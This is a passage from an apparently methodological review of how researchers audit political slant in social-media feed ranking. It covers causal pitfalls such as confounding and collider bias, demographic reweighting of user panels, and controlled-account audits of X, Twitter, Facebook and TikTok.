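Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, compared how two kinds of recommendation affect polarization. They gave language models the roles of 100 users with opinions between −1 and +1. In one condition, the recommender added new connections between users. In the other, it showed individual posts to extra people without changing the connections. Without recommendations, the variance of opinion ended at 0.64. Both kinds of recommendation raised it by 0.05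 to 0.12.

Part of that increase came from users seeing more posts. The differences shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08 when the number of exposures was matched. The simulated users also accepted every suggested connection and had no memory of earlier posts, so the figures are poor estimates of the size of the effect in people.

People may also resist a recommendation system's influence. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model users who know that content influences them and consume less of it, and prove that this can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in opinion. Such users could still distort an audit that weights people by viewing time, because those who cut back in response to the feed's influence would count for less.

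### What creators supply

Standardisation ignores how other users' clicks affect what each person sees. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read personalised lists of news, and their clicks and highlights changed the ranking for the next readers. When the ranking gave more weight to engagement and personalisation, items consumed by people with extreme views became more popular. Less extreme readers then saw these items more often and consumed more of them.

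Writers can respond to the ranking as well. If they learn that the ranked feed rewards a certain tone and move their posts 0.04 to the right, users of the chronological feed see those posts too. Both columns of the follow-list table would move by 0.04, and the gap between them would still be 0.15. Random assignment does not reveal this shift, because the two groups read the same writers.

This also makes some controls risky. An auditor who adjusts for posting style may remove part of the system's effect if authors adopted that style because the feed rewarded it. Advertising has a similar problem, since the delivery system partly determines who sees an ad.

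### When clicks record past recommendations

Auditors often want to adjust for users' interests, but clicks are an imperfect measure of those interests because people can only click on what they see. A person's preferences influence both their past clicks, which determine what the system recommends, and their next clicks. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) call this algorithmic confounding in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Anyone who studies clicks without accounting for recommendations will find it hard to tell whether people clicked on something because they liked it or because the system showed it to them.

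Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users under several recommenders, including an ideal one that knew everybody's true preferences. When they trained a recommender only once, similar users made slightly more similar choices for a while, then returned to the level seen under the ideal recommender. When they retrained it at every step on the clicks it had helped to produce, users' choices became more alike than their preferences warranted, with no benefit to the users.

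The finding that this confounding makes users more alike depends on how users are paired for comparison. Chaney and colleagues paired users whom the recommender judged to be alike. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) repeated the work but paired users by their true preferences, a change to one line out of hundreds in the code, and got starkly different results. The confounding itself does not depend on how users are paired.

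A slant audit can go wrong if it treats a person's viewing history as a fixed trait. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that past recommendations shape the history that the algorithm then responds to. If a feed has recommended right-wing videos for a year to a man with no strong views, his history looks like a conservative's. Comparing him with real conservatives on another feed would make the first feed look normal.

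*Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) argues that platforms can face hidden confounding even though they know every input to their own recommendations. It can arise when a model leaves out a user characteristic that influenced the recommendations in its data. The correction is to average over that characteristic, much as standardisation does, but outside auditors rarely know which characteristics a platform uses.

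A single snapshot can also mislead about the direction of change. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated recommenders using data on Amazon purchases and music listening. At the end of the simulation, users who accepted more recommendations could appear to have more varied tastes than those who accepted fewer. But with the acceptance rate held fixed, variety fell over time under every recommender. An audit that compares heavy and light users of a feed on one day could make the same mistake about slant.

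### Who agrees to be studied

An audit that covers only a system's remaining users can find a slant the system did not cause. Suppose a platform randomly assigns 1,000 people to a ranked feed and 1,000 to a chronological one. Half of each group follow politics closely and receive content with an average slant of +0.40 on either feed. The other half have little interest in politics and receive content with an average slant of 0.00 on either feed. Ranking therefore doesn't change the slant of anyone's content. But the people with little interest in politics find the ranked feed tiresome, and if some of them leave, the average slant among its remaining users rises.

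| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Politically interested users who stay | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 |
| Other users who stay | 450 of 500 | 150 of 500 |
| Mean slant among those who stay | +0.20 | +0.30 |

An auditor who studies current users finds that the ranked feed is 0.10 further right than the other feed. This false gap is due to collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence. Here the collider is whether a person stays, which depends on both the kind of feed and the person's interest in politics. Random assignment made feed and interest unrelated, but they are related among those who stay, because 75% of the remaining ranked-feed users are interested in politics, compared with 50% on the other feed. Standardising by interest would remove the gap, but only if users had been asked about their interest in politics.

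Agreeing to take part in research can have the same effect. If a feed makes some users distrust universities, they will be less willing to install a researcher's browser extension, and the panel will lack the people the feed influenced most. Morosini and colleagues add that auditors who recruit real users have limited control over what kinds of people they get and cannot fully observe what those people saw before.

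*A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier work that adjusting for a mediator can introduce collider bias as well as remove part of the effect. For example, a user with a mostly right-wing follow list on the ranked feed may be a moderate who accepted its suggestions, while a user with such a list on the chronological feed is more likely to be a committed conservative who found the accounts unaided. The conservative's list is probably also further right within that broad category. Comparing the two makes the ranked feed look less right-leaning than it is. The direct effect of +0.05 in the earlier example is therefore correct only if no unmeasured factor influences both the follow list and the slant.

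### Remedies and their limits

The simplest precaution is to adjust only for characteristics recorded before a person's first exposure, but these may not capture why people later choose one setting over another.

*Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) tested how well adjustment corrects for users' own choices. Twitter had run randomised experiments on four settings, including algorithmic ranking of the feed. Users in the treatment groups could opt out, and between 1% and 10% did. The researchers compared those who opted out with those who did not, using matching, regression and weighting, and checked their estimates against the randomised results. Every method performed poorly on all four settings, and on three of them the estimates had the wrong sign. The study did not measure political slant. Its experiments involved millions of users,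 so small samples do not explain the errors.

When characteristics change over time, auditors can use the g-formula, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in 1986. Write a₀ for the feed a person has in the first six months, l for their follow list at the end of those months, and a₁ for the feed they have in the next six. Their expected slant in the second period is then

Σ E[slant | a₀, a₁, l] × P(l | a₀)

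where the sum runs over the kinds of follow list. Ordinary standardisation gives both feeds the same weights. Here the weights are the shares of follow lists that each feed itself produces. With the figures in the follow-list table, the ranked feed scores 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.55 = +0.25 and the chronological feed scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.10, which recovers the total effect of +0.15.

In that example, a plain comparison of the two groups would have worked just as well, because the platform assigned the feeds at random. The formula becomes useful when users switch feeds. If users whose follow lists have filled with right-wing accounts are the most likely to turn ranking off, the list mediates the effect of ranking in the first six months and confounds its effect in the next six. An ordinary analysis is then biased whether or not it adjusts for the list. The g-formula can handle both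 roles, provided the auditor has measured everything that influenced both the switching and the slant.

It also requires people with the same history who received different treatment. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, explain why platforms seldom provide this. After many rounds of recommendations and clicks, few users share a history, and the system may treat those who do identically. Their method relies on outside shocks, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin that sends people to cryptocurrency videos and changes what the platform then recommends. It also assumes that only the most recent period has a direct effect. A follow list built up over years would fit that assumption only if the auditor included it in the data recorded about each user.

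An auditor who cannot estimate an effect may still be able to bound it. In the retention example, 400 of the original 1,000 users left, and their slant, had they stayed, could be anywhere from −1 to +1. The average for all 1,000 therefore lies between −0.20 and +0.60. That range includes the true value, zero, but is too wide to show which way the feed leans.

*Performative Prediction* (2023) offers a different kind of bound. A platform's power to change what people do is at least as large as the measured effect of any one action it could take, such as moving an item up the page. The total effect of what the platform has done could still be smaller than this minimum, because direct and indirect effects can work in opposite directions and cancel out.

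Data from outside the panel can also help. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2025), which studies access to liver transplant lists, describes an adjustment that combines a selected sample with external data. An auditor could use a national survey as the external data, as long as it recorded whatever influenced people's willingness to take part in the panel.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a mediator by setting it themselves. *Instability Floors* (2026), an audit of AI agents that make clinical decisions, proposes forcing an earlier step to one value and then the other, and running the later steps under each. It rejects sorting cases by how the earlier step turned out. Auditors of a feed could assign the follow list in the same way, using accounts they control.

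Randomisation gives the most direct estimate of the total effect when a platform assigns people to a feed on the day they join, keeps them on it for a long time and follows up those who leave. But people on the chronological feed will still follow people on the ranked one. Zhang and colleagues simulated such tests for friend recommendations and corrected the results for links between people in different arms of the test. The corrected estimates of the effect on the share of friendships within groups were still too high for one recommender and too low for another, and in most cases they became less accurate over time.

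### Why a mature platform may have no unexposed baseline

When a platform that has ranked its feed for a decade switches ranking off, its users keep the follow lists and opinions they acquired while it was on. An experiment on existing users therefore measures what happens when ranking stops, which can differ a great deal from what would have happened had it never begun. In an example from Milli and colleagues, people who never receive friend suggestions may drift away because they never build a network, but people who turn suggestions off after a year may stay because they already have their friends.

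In *To Recommend or Not?*, Chang and Ugander (2021) say the missing comparison is a credible account of what users would do without a recommender, and they try to supply one with a model. In the model, a person searching unassisted knows their own taste but has only a vague idea of each film, while a recommender has accurate information about the films but only imprecise information about the person.

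A standard statistical technique that pulls uncertain estimates towards the average makes the chosen films more varied in the first version and less varied in the second. An auditor who uses a modelled baseline therefore relies on assumptions about how people would search for political content on their own, which users of a mature platform may no longer do. New users come closest to an unexposed group, but they too find posts written for the ranked feed and a membership that the feed helped to select.

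## Studies of real users matched or reweighted by demographics

Auditors who can't get a platform's own records can pay people to install software that copies what appears in their feeds. The people who agree are seldom typical of the platform's users, so researchers often match or weight them by age, gender, party and similar characteristics. How much this adjustment helps depends on whether the researchers also recorded what the same people would have seen without the ranking system.

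### Two feeds from each person

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 US Twitter users in February 2023 through an online marketplace for paid research tasks. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed, while the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both sets in random order, placing each political tweet on a scale from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right).

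In the sample, 618 participants (76.7%) were left-leaning and 188 were right-leaning. The sample was also young, with people under 35 making up 53% of it, compared with 33% of the Twitter users in the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), a large national survey.

Milli and colleagues averaged over the participants as recruited, but also published the ratings from left-leaning and right-leaning users separately. The table below shows the average slants calculated from those ratings and the results of reweighting them. The differences are calculated from unrounded figures.

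| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning users | −0.48 | −0.40 | +0.08 |
| Right-leaning users | +0.25 | +0.27 | +0.02 |
| All users as recruited | −0.31 | −0.24 | +0.07 |
| Half left-leaning, half right-leaning | −0.11 | −0.07 | +0.05 |

Giving the two sides equal weight moves the ranked feed's slant by 0.17, more than twice the effect of the ranking system itself. Reweighting changes that effect much less, from +0.07 to +0.05. A left-leaning user's choice of accounts pulls both of that user's feeds to the left, so most of the pull cancels when one feed's slant is subtracted from the other's. No mix of the two groups would reverse the sign of the effect, because ranking moved the average to the right for both. For right-leaning users, though, the shift is so small that it could easily be chance.

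The averages also don't reflect a change in how extreme the tweets were. Among left-leaning users, the share of political tweets from the right or far right doubled, from 8% to 16%. Among right-leaning users, the share of far-left tweets rose from 4% to 8% and the share of far-right tweets from 9% to 11%.

This comparison captures only the direct effect of ranking, since the ranked feed had already influenced whom people followed. It also relies on readers' own judgements of what counts as left or right. Still, comparing each person with themselves makes matching unnecessary. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, switching 243 X users between the two timelines a week at a time.

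### Pairing left-leaning users with right-leaning ones

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to examine which accounts gained from ranking. The researchers kept all 188 right-leaning participants, paired each with a different left-leaning one, and excluded the other 430. Each pair consists of two people with opposite politics on the same platform, rather than similar users of two platforms.

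The researchers paired participants by race, gender, education, age group, household income and main reason for using Twitter. They gave every variable equal weight, calculated the distance between each right-leaning participant and each left-leaning one, and matched each right-leaning participant with the nearest left-leaning one still available. They checked the result with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two groups have identical distributions and grows as the distributions become more different.

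| Characteristic | Divergence before matching | Divergence after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.134 | 0.043 |
| Age | 0.087 | 0.030 |
| Reason for using Twitter | 0.077 | 0.031 |
| Race | 0.155 | 0.101 |
| Income | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| Education | 0.083 | 0.092 |

Matching made the groups much more similar in gender, age and reason for use. The balance on income hardly changed, race remained the least balanced characteristic, and the balance on education became slightly worse. Matching can worsen the balance on one characteristic because it picks the closest person overall, who may differ more on that characteristic.

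The imbalance in education can't distort the comparison of one person's two feeds, since that person's education is the same in both. It could still affect the results through the slant scores. Efstratiou and colleagues scored each account by the share of its followers in the sample who were right-leaning, from 0 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning). The mix of people in the sample therefore affects these scores as well as whose feeds are averaged.

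If one in ten participants on each side followed an account, it would have about 62 left-leaning followers and 19 right-leaning ones in the full sample. Its score would be 0.23, so it would look left-leaning. In the matched sample, it would have 19 of each and score 0.5. The researchers adjusted for this in the full sample by moving the cut-off to match the sample's proportions of left- and right-leaning participants.

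Demographics can affect the score in the same way. If the left-leaning participants were younger than the right-leaning ones, a video game account popular with the young would score as left-leaning even if it never posted about politics. Matching on age reduces this problem. That is its main benefit here, because the researchers could have balanced the sizes of the two groups by drawing 188 left-leaning participants at random.

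Many accounts had only a few followers in the sample, which made their scores noisy. The researchers therefore put an 80% confidence interval around each score and called an account left or right only if the whole interval fell on one side of 0.5. About 10% of accounts met this criterion, and the rest counted as neutral. Intervals from 70% to 95% and several fixed cut-offs gave consistent results.

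### Which accounts gained

The ranked feed generally showed right-leaning accounts to more of the matched participants than the chronological feed did, and left-leaning accounts to fewer. Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, gained the most. His account, which scored as right-leaning, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 matched participants and in the ranked feeds of 179. The accounts that lost the most reach were mostly news organisations, including the Associated Press and the *New York Times*, along with the satirical site The Onion.

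Efstratiou and colleagues report largely the same patterns in the unmatched sample of 806. This fits the reweighted figures above, in which changing the mix of users altered the effect of ranking only modestly.

They also used the full sample to check whether the shift merely reflected whom people followed. For each party, they calculated how many accounts of each leaning would appear if the ranked feed had the same proportions as the participants' follow lists. The table shows how far the actual numbers differed from those calculated numbers.

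| Participants' party | Left-leaning accounts | Neutral accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −14% | −2% | +105% |
| Independents | −20% | −2% | +31% |
| Republicans | −28% | −11% | +13% |

The Republican row is better evidence of a tilt than the doubling in the Democratic row. Only about 7% of the accounts Democrats followed were right-leaning, so a feed that mixed in popular accounts at random would have raised that share considerably. The same feed would also have shown Republicans more left-leaning accounts, since only 6% of the accounts they followed were left-leaning. Republicans instead saw 28% fewer than expected, so random mixing can't explain the shift to the right in both parties' feeds.

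For right-leaning users, the account scores show a clearer shift than the tweet ratings. The account scores include nonpolitical posts from right-leaning accounts, such as jokes or rocket launches, while the tweet ratings cover only posts that the reader considered political.

### Whether account behaviour explains the tilt

Accounts on the two sides behaved differently. Efstratiou and colleagues used a language model to classify tweets by whether they were political and whether they stirred up conflict. They also recorded each account's verification status and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it since buying Twitter. The table covers the 2,667 accounts that at least three matched participants followed.

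| | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accounts | 671 | 1,408 | 588 |
| Average share of tweets stirring up conflict | 22% | 12% | 30% |
| Average share of political tweets | 49% | 23% | 51% |
| Verified as a business or government account | 12% | 20% | 11% |
| Replied to or retweeted by Musk | 4% | 6% | 17% |

The researchers then fitted a regression to predict how many more of the 376 participants saw an account in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This difference was larger for accounts that posted more agitating tweets or that Musk had interacted with, and smaller for accounts that posted more about politics, included more links, or had business or government verification. After controlling for these factors, right-leaning accounts did no better than neutral ones (p = 0.92), but left-leaning accounts still did worse (p < 0.001).

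Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained because they acted in ways the algorithm rewarded, and not necessarily because of their politics. This is a reasonable reading of the coefficient for the right, but it doesn't explain the penalty on the left. The regression predicts that a left-leaning account will do worse than a neutral one with the same number of followers, posting habits and history with Musk. A system that treated the two sides symmetrically would not penalize one and have no effect on the other.

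Mislabelled accounts may also have weakened the estimates. An account with exactly three followers in the sample counted as partisan only if all three were on the same side, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time if its true audience were evenly split. Requiring four or five followers instead gave effects in the same directions, so mislabelling is unlikely to account for the whole pattern.

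Whether a left-right difference explained by the controls still counts as slant in the algorithm depends on what each control represents. The controls for agitation and Musk are the ones that separate left from right. Verification barely does, because business and government accounts were about equally common on both sides, and neither does political posting.

It is strange to hold Musk's attention constant in an audit of his own platform. Suppose a firm pays men more than women, and the gap disappears once an economist adjusts for whom the owner has praised. If the owner praises men four times as often, the adjustment helps explain the gap but doesn't justify it. Musk interacted with 17% of right-leaning accounts and 4% of left-leaning ones. An interaction was associated with 1.5 more participants seeing an account, so the difference in his attention corresponds to about 0.19 more participants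 seeing the average right-leaning account than the average left-leaning one.

Musk may also have replied to some accounts because their tweets were already spreading, since his recorded interactions run up to the end of the data collection. Twitter may have given his own tweets special treatment. Milli and colleagues note that the newsletter Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had deployed code to boost them, which Musk denied.

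Agitation is easier to defend as an innocent explanation than retweets by Musk, because account owners choose what they post but not whether Musk retweets them. A ranking rule that rewards conflict wherever it appears will favour whichever side posts more of it, even if the rule doesn't use anyone's politics. But agitation could also be a mediator, if people learned to post that way because the ranked feed rewarded it. The measure of agitation is also rough. When one of the researchers labelled 200 tweets to check the language model, it achieved an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.7 out of 1.

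Rewarding agitation also may not have given users what they wanted. Participants in the original study valued the political tweets in their ranked feeds 0.18 standard deviations less than those in their chronological feeds.

The controls are therefore more informative about how the tilt operated than about whether it existed. They weaken the case that Twitter's code promoted tweets for being right-wing, and they give engineers two places to look for a remedy. But whatever the reason, users still saw more right-leaning accounts with ranking on. Efstratiou and colleagues also caution that their findings are not necessarily causal, because users were not randomly assigned to different feeds.

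### Reweighting a panel without a comparator

In a contrasting study of Facebook, researchers had weights but no second feed for comparison. For *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,115 Americans through a survey company and collected lists of the public pages and groups these participants followed, 251,220 in total. From a 10% sample of these sources, they retrieved 193 million posts published between 2012 and 2023. A language model then identified the political posts and scored each from 0 (left) to 100 (right).

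The panel had too many women and too few people aged 18 to 24. The researchers weighted it by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by party, to make it resemble the wider population. After weighting, political posts made up about 18% of what the pages offered, ranging from 12% for the youngest users to 25% for those aged 65 or over.

Most political posts scored between 40 and 60. The clearest demographic gap was by ethnicity. Black users followed sources whose posts were further left than those from the sources White users followed. The gaps by age and gender are much less certain, because the paper contradicts itself about them. Its main results describe 18- to 24-year-olds as the most left-leaning group and people over 55 as right-leaning. But its appendix, which counts only posts scoring below 40 or above 60, reports that 65.4% of those for the youngest group were right-leaning. The main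 text also says that men were exposed to more right-leaning content, while the appendix, discussing the same figures, says that women were exposed to slightly more.

The two results on age could both be correct. If 90% of a group's political posts scored 45 and the other 10% scored 70, the average would be 47.5, slightly left of centre, but the only posts outside the middle band would be right-leaning. Zaman and colleagues do not offer that explanation, though, and it would not resolve the contradiction over gender. Neither the age gap nor the gender gap is reliable enough to provide the slant of each stratum in a standardised comparison.

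Even perfectly measured gaps would describe only what pages published for their followers, not what Facebook showed them. According to Meta's reports, followed sources accounted for 30% to 40% of feed views in 2021 and 2022, with the rest coming from friends, recommended accounts and other sources. If Facebook had promoted every right-leaning post from those pages and demoted every left-leaning one, the data would look the same. Weighting can make an unrepresentative panel better reflect what Americans follow, but it can't supply the missing comparator.

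Zaman and colleagues come closest to measuring a system effect when they analyse changes to Facebook's ranking. They used earlier trends to predict what would have happened without each change. After the January 2018 update, which favoured posts that started conversations, the political share of posts was 15.5% higher in the first year than predicted, while the number of political posts barely changed. Their data record what pages posted, so a more direct reading is that pages published less non-political material, although the researchers infer that the update filtered such material out of people's feeds. The analysis also measures the amount of political content, not its slant.

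Zaman and colleagues report only weighted results, so readers have to infer the effect of the weights. Moving 10% of the panel from the oldest group to the youngest would lower the overall political share by about 1.3 percentage points from 18%. The weights would affect the gap between those two groups even less, because they don't change what anyone follows.

### What other panels do with weights

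Other kinds of social media research involve the same choices about weighting targets and extreme weights. In *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked 203 US users of X which posts they would "like". They raked the sample to match Pew Research Center figures on age, gender, education, political leaning, income and type of area.

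Their target population was X's US users, which suits a study of X alone. An auditor comparing X with Facebook would need the same target population for both panels.

After raking, the sample closely matched Pew's figures. Chuai and colleagues report the participants' demographics with and without weights, but do not do the same for their results. The match shows that the raking procedure worked, but the volunteers in each group may still differ from the people who did not take part, and the conclusions may depend heavily on a few participants with large weights.

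*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 US election, raked a panel of adults aged 18 to 45 to figures from the 2020 ANES. The researchers capped the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles to stop a few people from dominating, and the weighted panel still matched its targets. However, those targets were four years old, and social media audiences can change a good deal in that time.

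*Whose Values?* (2025) used a simpler correction. It collected the algorithmic and Following feeds of 281 X users, with quotas for age, ethnicity, gender and party. It recruited only 92 of the 109 people it wanted aged 55 or over, so it sampled 18.4% more posts from those 92. This restores the older group's share of the data, but the sample would still misrepresent older users if those who declined used X differently from those who took part.

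People who drop out after joining create a similar gap, which can be large. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment that altered people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, 17,095 users installed a browser extension in summer 2024. Only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 5,294 still had it the following January. The researchers also recruited only people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, which excluded anyone who relies on a phone.

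Demographic weights can correct the share of young women in such a panel, but they can't correct for differences between the young women who kept the extension and those who removed it. Suppose half of them kept it and their feeds had an average slant of 0.00, while the feeds of the half who removed it averaged +0.20. The true average for young women is +0.10, but their estimated average stays at 0.00 no matter how much weight the remaining half receives.

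Recording two feeds for each person would help if those who left the panel differed only in having more right-leaning tastes, because their tastes would influence both feeds. It would not help if they left because ranking had moved their feeds further than other people's, since the panel would then have too few of the users whom the system affected most.

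## Audits with controlled accounts

Some auditors avoid depending on volunteers by creating controlled accounts, often called sock puppets, on the platform. They decide what each profile displays and how the account behaves, then record what appears in its feed. The auditors don't need to adjust statistically for the characteristics they set. But the results can be misleading if no real person behaves as the accounts do.

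### Changing the label but not the behaviour

If 55-year-olds on X see more right-leaning posts than 25-year-olds, X might be responding to the ages on their profiles, or to what people of those ages click on and follow. Standardising by age doesn't separate these two effects, because the slant of the posts each age group sees can reflect both.

Morosini and colleagues designed an audit that does. They write π for a user's policy, the rule by which the user decides what to do with each post, and s for a signal the platform can see, such as a displayed age. The policy-conditional signal response is

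Δπ(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

where Y is an outcome, such as the share of right-leaning posts in the feed, and E is its expected value. If s₀ is 25 and s₁ is 55, this is how much the feed changes when the same user displays an age of 55 instead of 25. A comparison of real people estimates E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀] instead, so behaviour changes along with age.

To measure how X responds to a displayed age, an auditor makes many copies of one invented user and randomly chooses which of two ages each copy displays. The result applies only to users who behave like that one. It also leaves out differences in behaviour between age groups, which standardisation takes into account. Even if X ignored the displayed age, older people could still get different feeds because they click on different things, so an auditor comparing two platforms would still need to adjust for age.

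### What 1,120 accounts saw on X

Morosini and colleagues ran their accounts from the US presidential election on 5 November 2024 to 28 November. They wrote 14 personas, each combining an age, gender, race, education and location with one of nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. Each persona had 80 accounts. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to role-play the persona and select a response to every post: like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

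For each persona, 20 accounts displayed the persona's own details, 20 displayed a different age, 20 a different gender and 20 a different location. X could read the age from the account's birth date, and could infer gender from the display name and location from the IP address. The model received the same persona description for all 80 accounts, so the rule behind their behaviour didn't change.

Every account spent four sessions a day on X's ranked feed and four on its chronological feed. Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feed and about 18.4% of the ranked feed, a relative increase of 23.3%. Left-leaning posts made up 6.5% of the chronological feed and about 6.1% of the ranked feed, a difference small enough to be chance. If right-leaning posts count as +1, left-leaning posts as −1 and all others as 0, the ranked feed's average score was about 0.04 further right than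 the chronological feed's.

The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in the ranked feed, by the politics of the persona.

| Kind of post | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Political | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% |

The −1.4% and −4.0% are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Right-leaning posts gained about equally with both groups, which looks more like a general tilt than a response to each user's politics. But the loss of left-leaning posts occurred only with right-leaning personas.

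The researchers fixed each persona's politics before it used X, so the platform could not have changed them, but it could influence whom the accounts followed. GPT-4o chose the initial follows from X's suggestions, and the accounts could follow more people as they browsed. The chronological feed contained more than twice as much right-leaning as left-leaning content, and the 0.04 figure excludes any part of that imbalance caused by X's suggestions. The ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the figure measures the effect of switching feeds, not of reordering the same posts.

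### Why the average hides differences between personas

The displayed details made little difference on average across the 14 personas. Morosini and colleagues estimated 18 average effects, one for each combination of three kinds of detail and six kinds of content. Two were significant at the 5% level, but neither remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

These averages are too imprecise to show that X ignores the details. Displaying an older age increased the ranked feed's extra right-leaning content by an estimated 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval −0.2 to +2.2). The ranked feed added about 3.5 points of right-leaning content in total, so the data are compatible with an age effect more than half that size.

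The results for individual personas varied more than chance would explain. Of 252 effects, 26 were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 expected by chance. For left-leaning content, 7 of 42 were significant, and the effects ran in both directions. Some differences in direction are expected because the age change made some personas older and others younger. But the averages accounted for this, so a uniform response to age should have appeared in them. With only 20 accounts per persona in each condition, the evidence that personas differed is stronger than the evidence for the effect on any one persona.

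When an effect runs in different directions for different groups, its standardised average depends heavily on the target population. If displaying an older age moved conservatives' feeds to the right and progressives' feeds equally far to the left, the average effect would be zero in a population split evenly between the two, even though everyone's feed would have changed.

### Follow lists and ranking

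Controlled accounts also let researchers set the follow list, which is a mediator for real users. In *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025) started 20 accounts with one follow each, split evenly between Democratic and Republican candidates for the US Senate. Twice a day for several weeks, each account followed six more users. Half of the accounts followed people whom their existing follows had retweeted, and half followed people Twitter suggested. The accounts never liked or posted anything.

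During the November 2022 midterm elections, the researchers collected 90,544 tweets from the ranked and chronological feeds of the 18 accounts with complete data. They scored each tweet's author from −1 (left-leaning) to +1 (right-leaning), based on whom the author retweeted. In their statistical model, ranking moved the average author score 0.12 to the right, while having a right-leaning network instead of a left-leaning one moved it by 1.54.

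Duskin and colleagues conclude that the network matters more than the algorithm. That is true of the networks they compared, which were very far apart, with average scores of −0.65 and +0.72. But if the relationship is linear, two networks only 0.2 apart would produce feeds about 0.22 apart, less than twice the effect of ranking. The network is also not purely the user's choice, since Twitter suggested whom to follow for half of these accounts. Regardless of how many tweets the researchers collected, they had only five left-leaning networks, five right-leaning ones and eight in between.

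The choice of baseline affects how to interpret the 0.12. Accounts with left-leaning networks had chronological feeds further left than the average of the people they followed, so ranking brought their feeds closer to that average. For accounts with neutral networks, the ranked feed was to the right of both the chronological feed and the average of the people they followed.

In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) studied recommended posts from people the user doesn't follow. These posts have no chronological version, so the researchers needed something else to compare them with. They ran 120 accounts on X for about six weeks around the 2024 election. Thirty followed left-leaning media and politicians, 30 followed right-leaning ones, 30 followed a balanced selection, and 30 followed nobody.

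Left-leaning accounts saw more of left-leaning users and less of right-leaning users than the balanced accounts did, and the reverse was true for right-leaning accounts. This pattern can occur alongside the one Morosini and colleagues found, in which right-leaning posts gained with both groups. Suppose a left-leaning account follows people whose posts average −0.4, and X recommends posts averaging −0.2 to it and posts averaging 0 to a balanced account. The left-leaning account's recommendations are then 0.2 to the left of the balanced account's and 0.2 to the right of the posts from people it follows.

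The accounts that followed nobody show what X recommends when it has almost no information about a user, though they did have randomly chosen interests and displayed ages in the late twenties or early thirties. Among the 20 users X recommended most to these accounts, right-leaning users received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning users 13%. Among the top 100, the figures were 31% and 21%. These figures don't show why X leaned right by default. A feed that promoted the most popular posts would also lean right if right-leaning users were posting more of them.

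### TikTok and the supply of videos

TikTok's main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so an auditor has no chronological version to compare it with. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared Democratic accounts with Republican ones. Every week, the researchers set up 21 phones with new accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia, using false location data. Most accounts spent a day playing up to 400 videos from one party's supporters. The rest, all in Georgia, had no political training. Over the next six days, each account played up to ten seconds of every video TikTok recommended.

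Over 27 weeks, 323 of the 567 runs produced enough data, with more than 280,000 recommendations. Language models classified the recommendations that had transcripts, about a quarter of them. Democracy Reporting International reviewed these experiments. Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more own-party content (11.8% in the more detailed results), and Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more cross-party content.

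The difference came mainly from videos attacking an account's own party. Anti-Democratic videos had a 14.2% share among Democratic-trained accounts, while anti-Republican videos had a 5.8% share among Republican-trained accounts. Videos praising the other party were rare for both groups, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

An algorithm that treated both sides alike could produce such a gap if TikTok had more Republican videos to recommend. Suppose 60% of partisan videos are Republican, and the feed doubles the odds that a partisan video comes from the account's own side. A Republican account's odds of getting a Republican video rise from 1.5 to 3, so 75% of its partisan videos come from its own side. A Democratic account's odds of getting a Democratic video rise from 0.67 to 1.33, so 57% of its partisan videos do. This is a gap of 18 percentage points.

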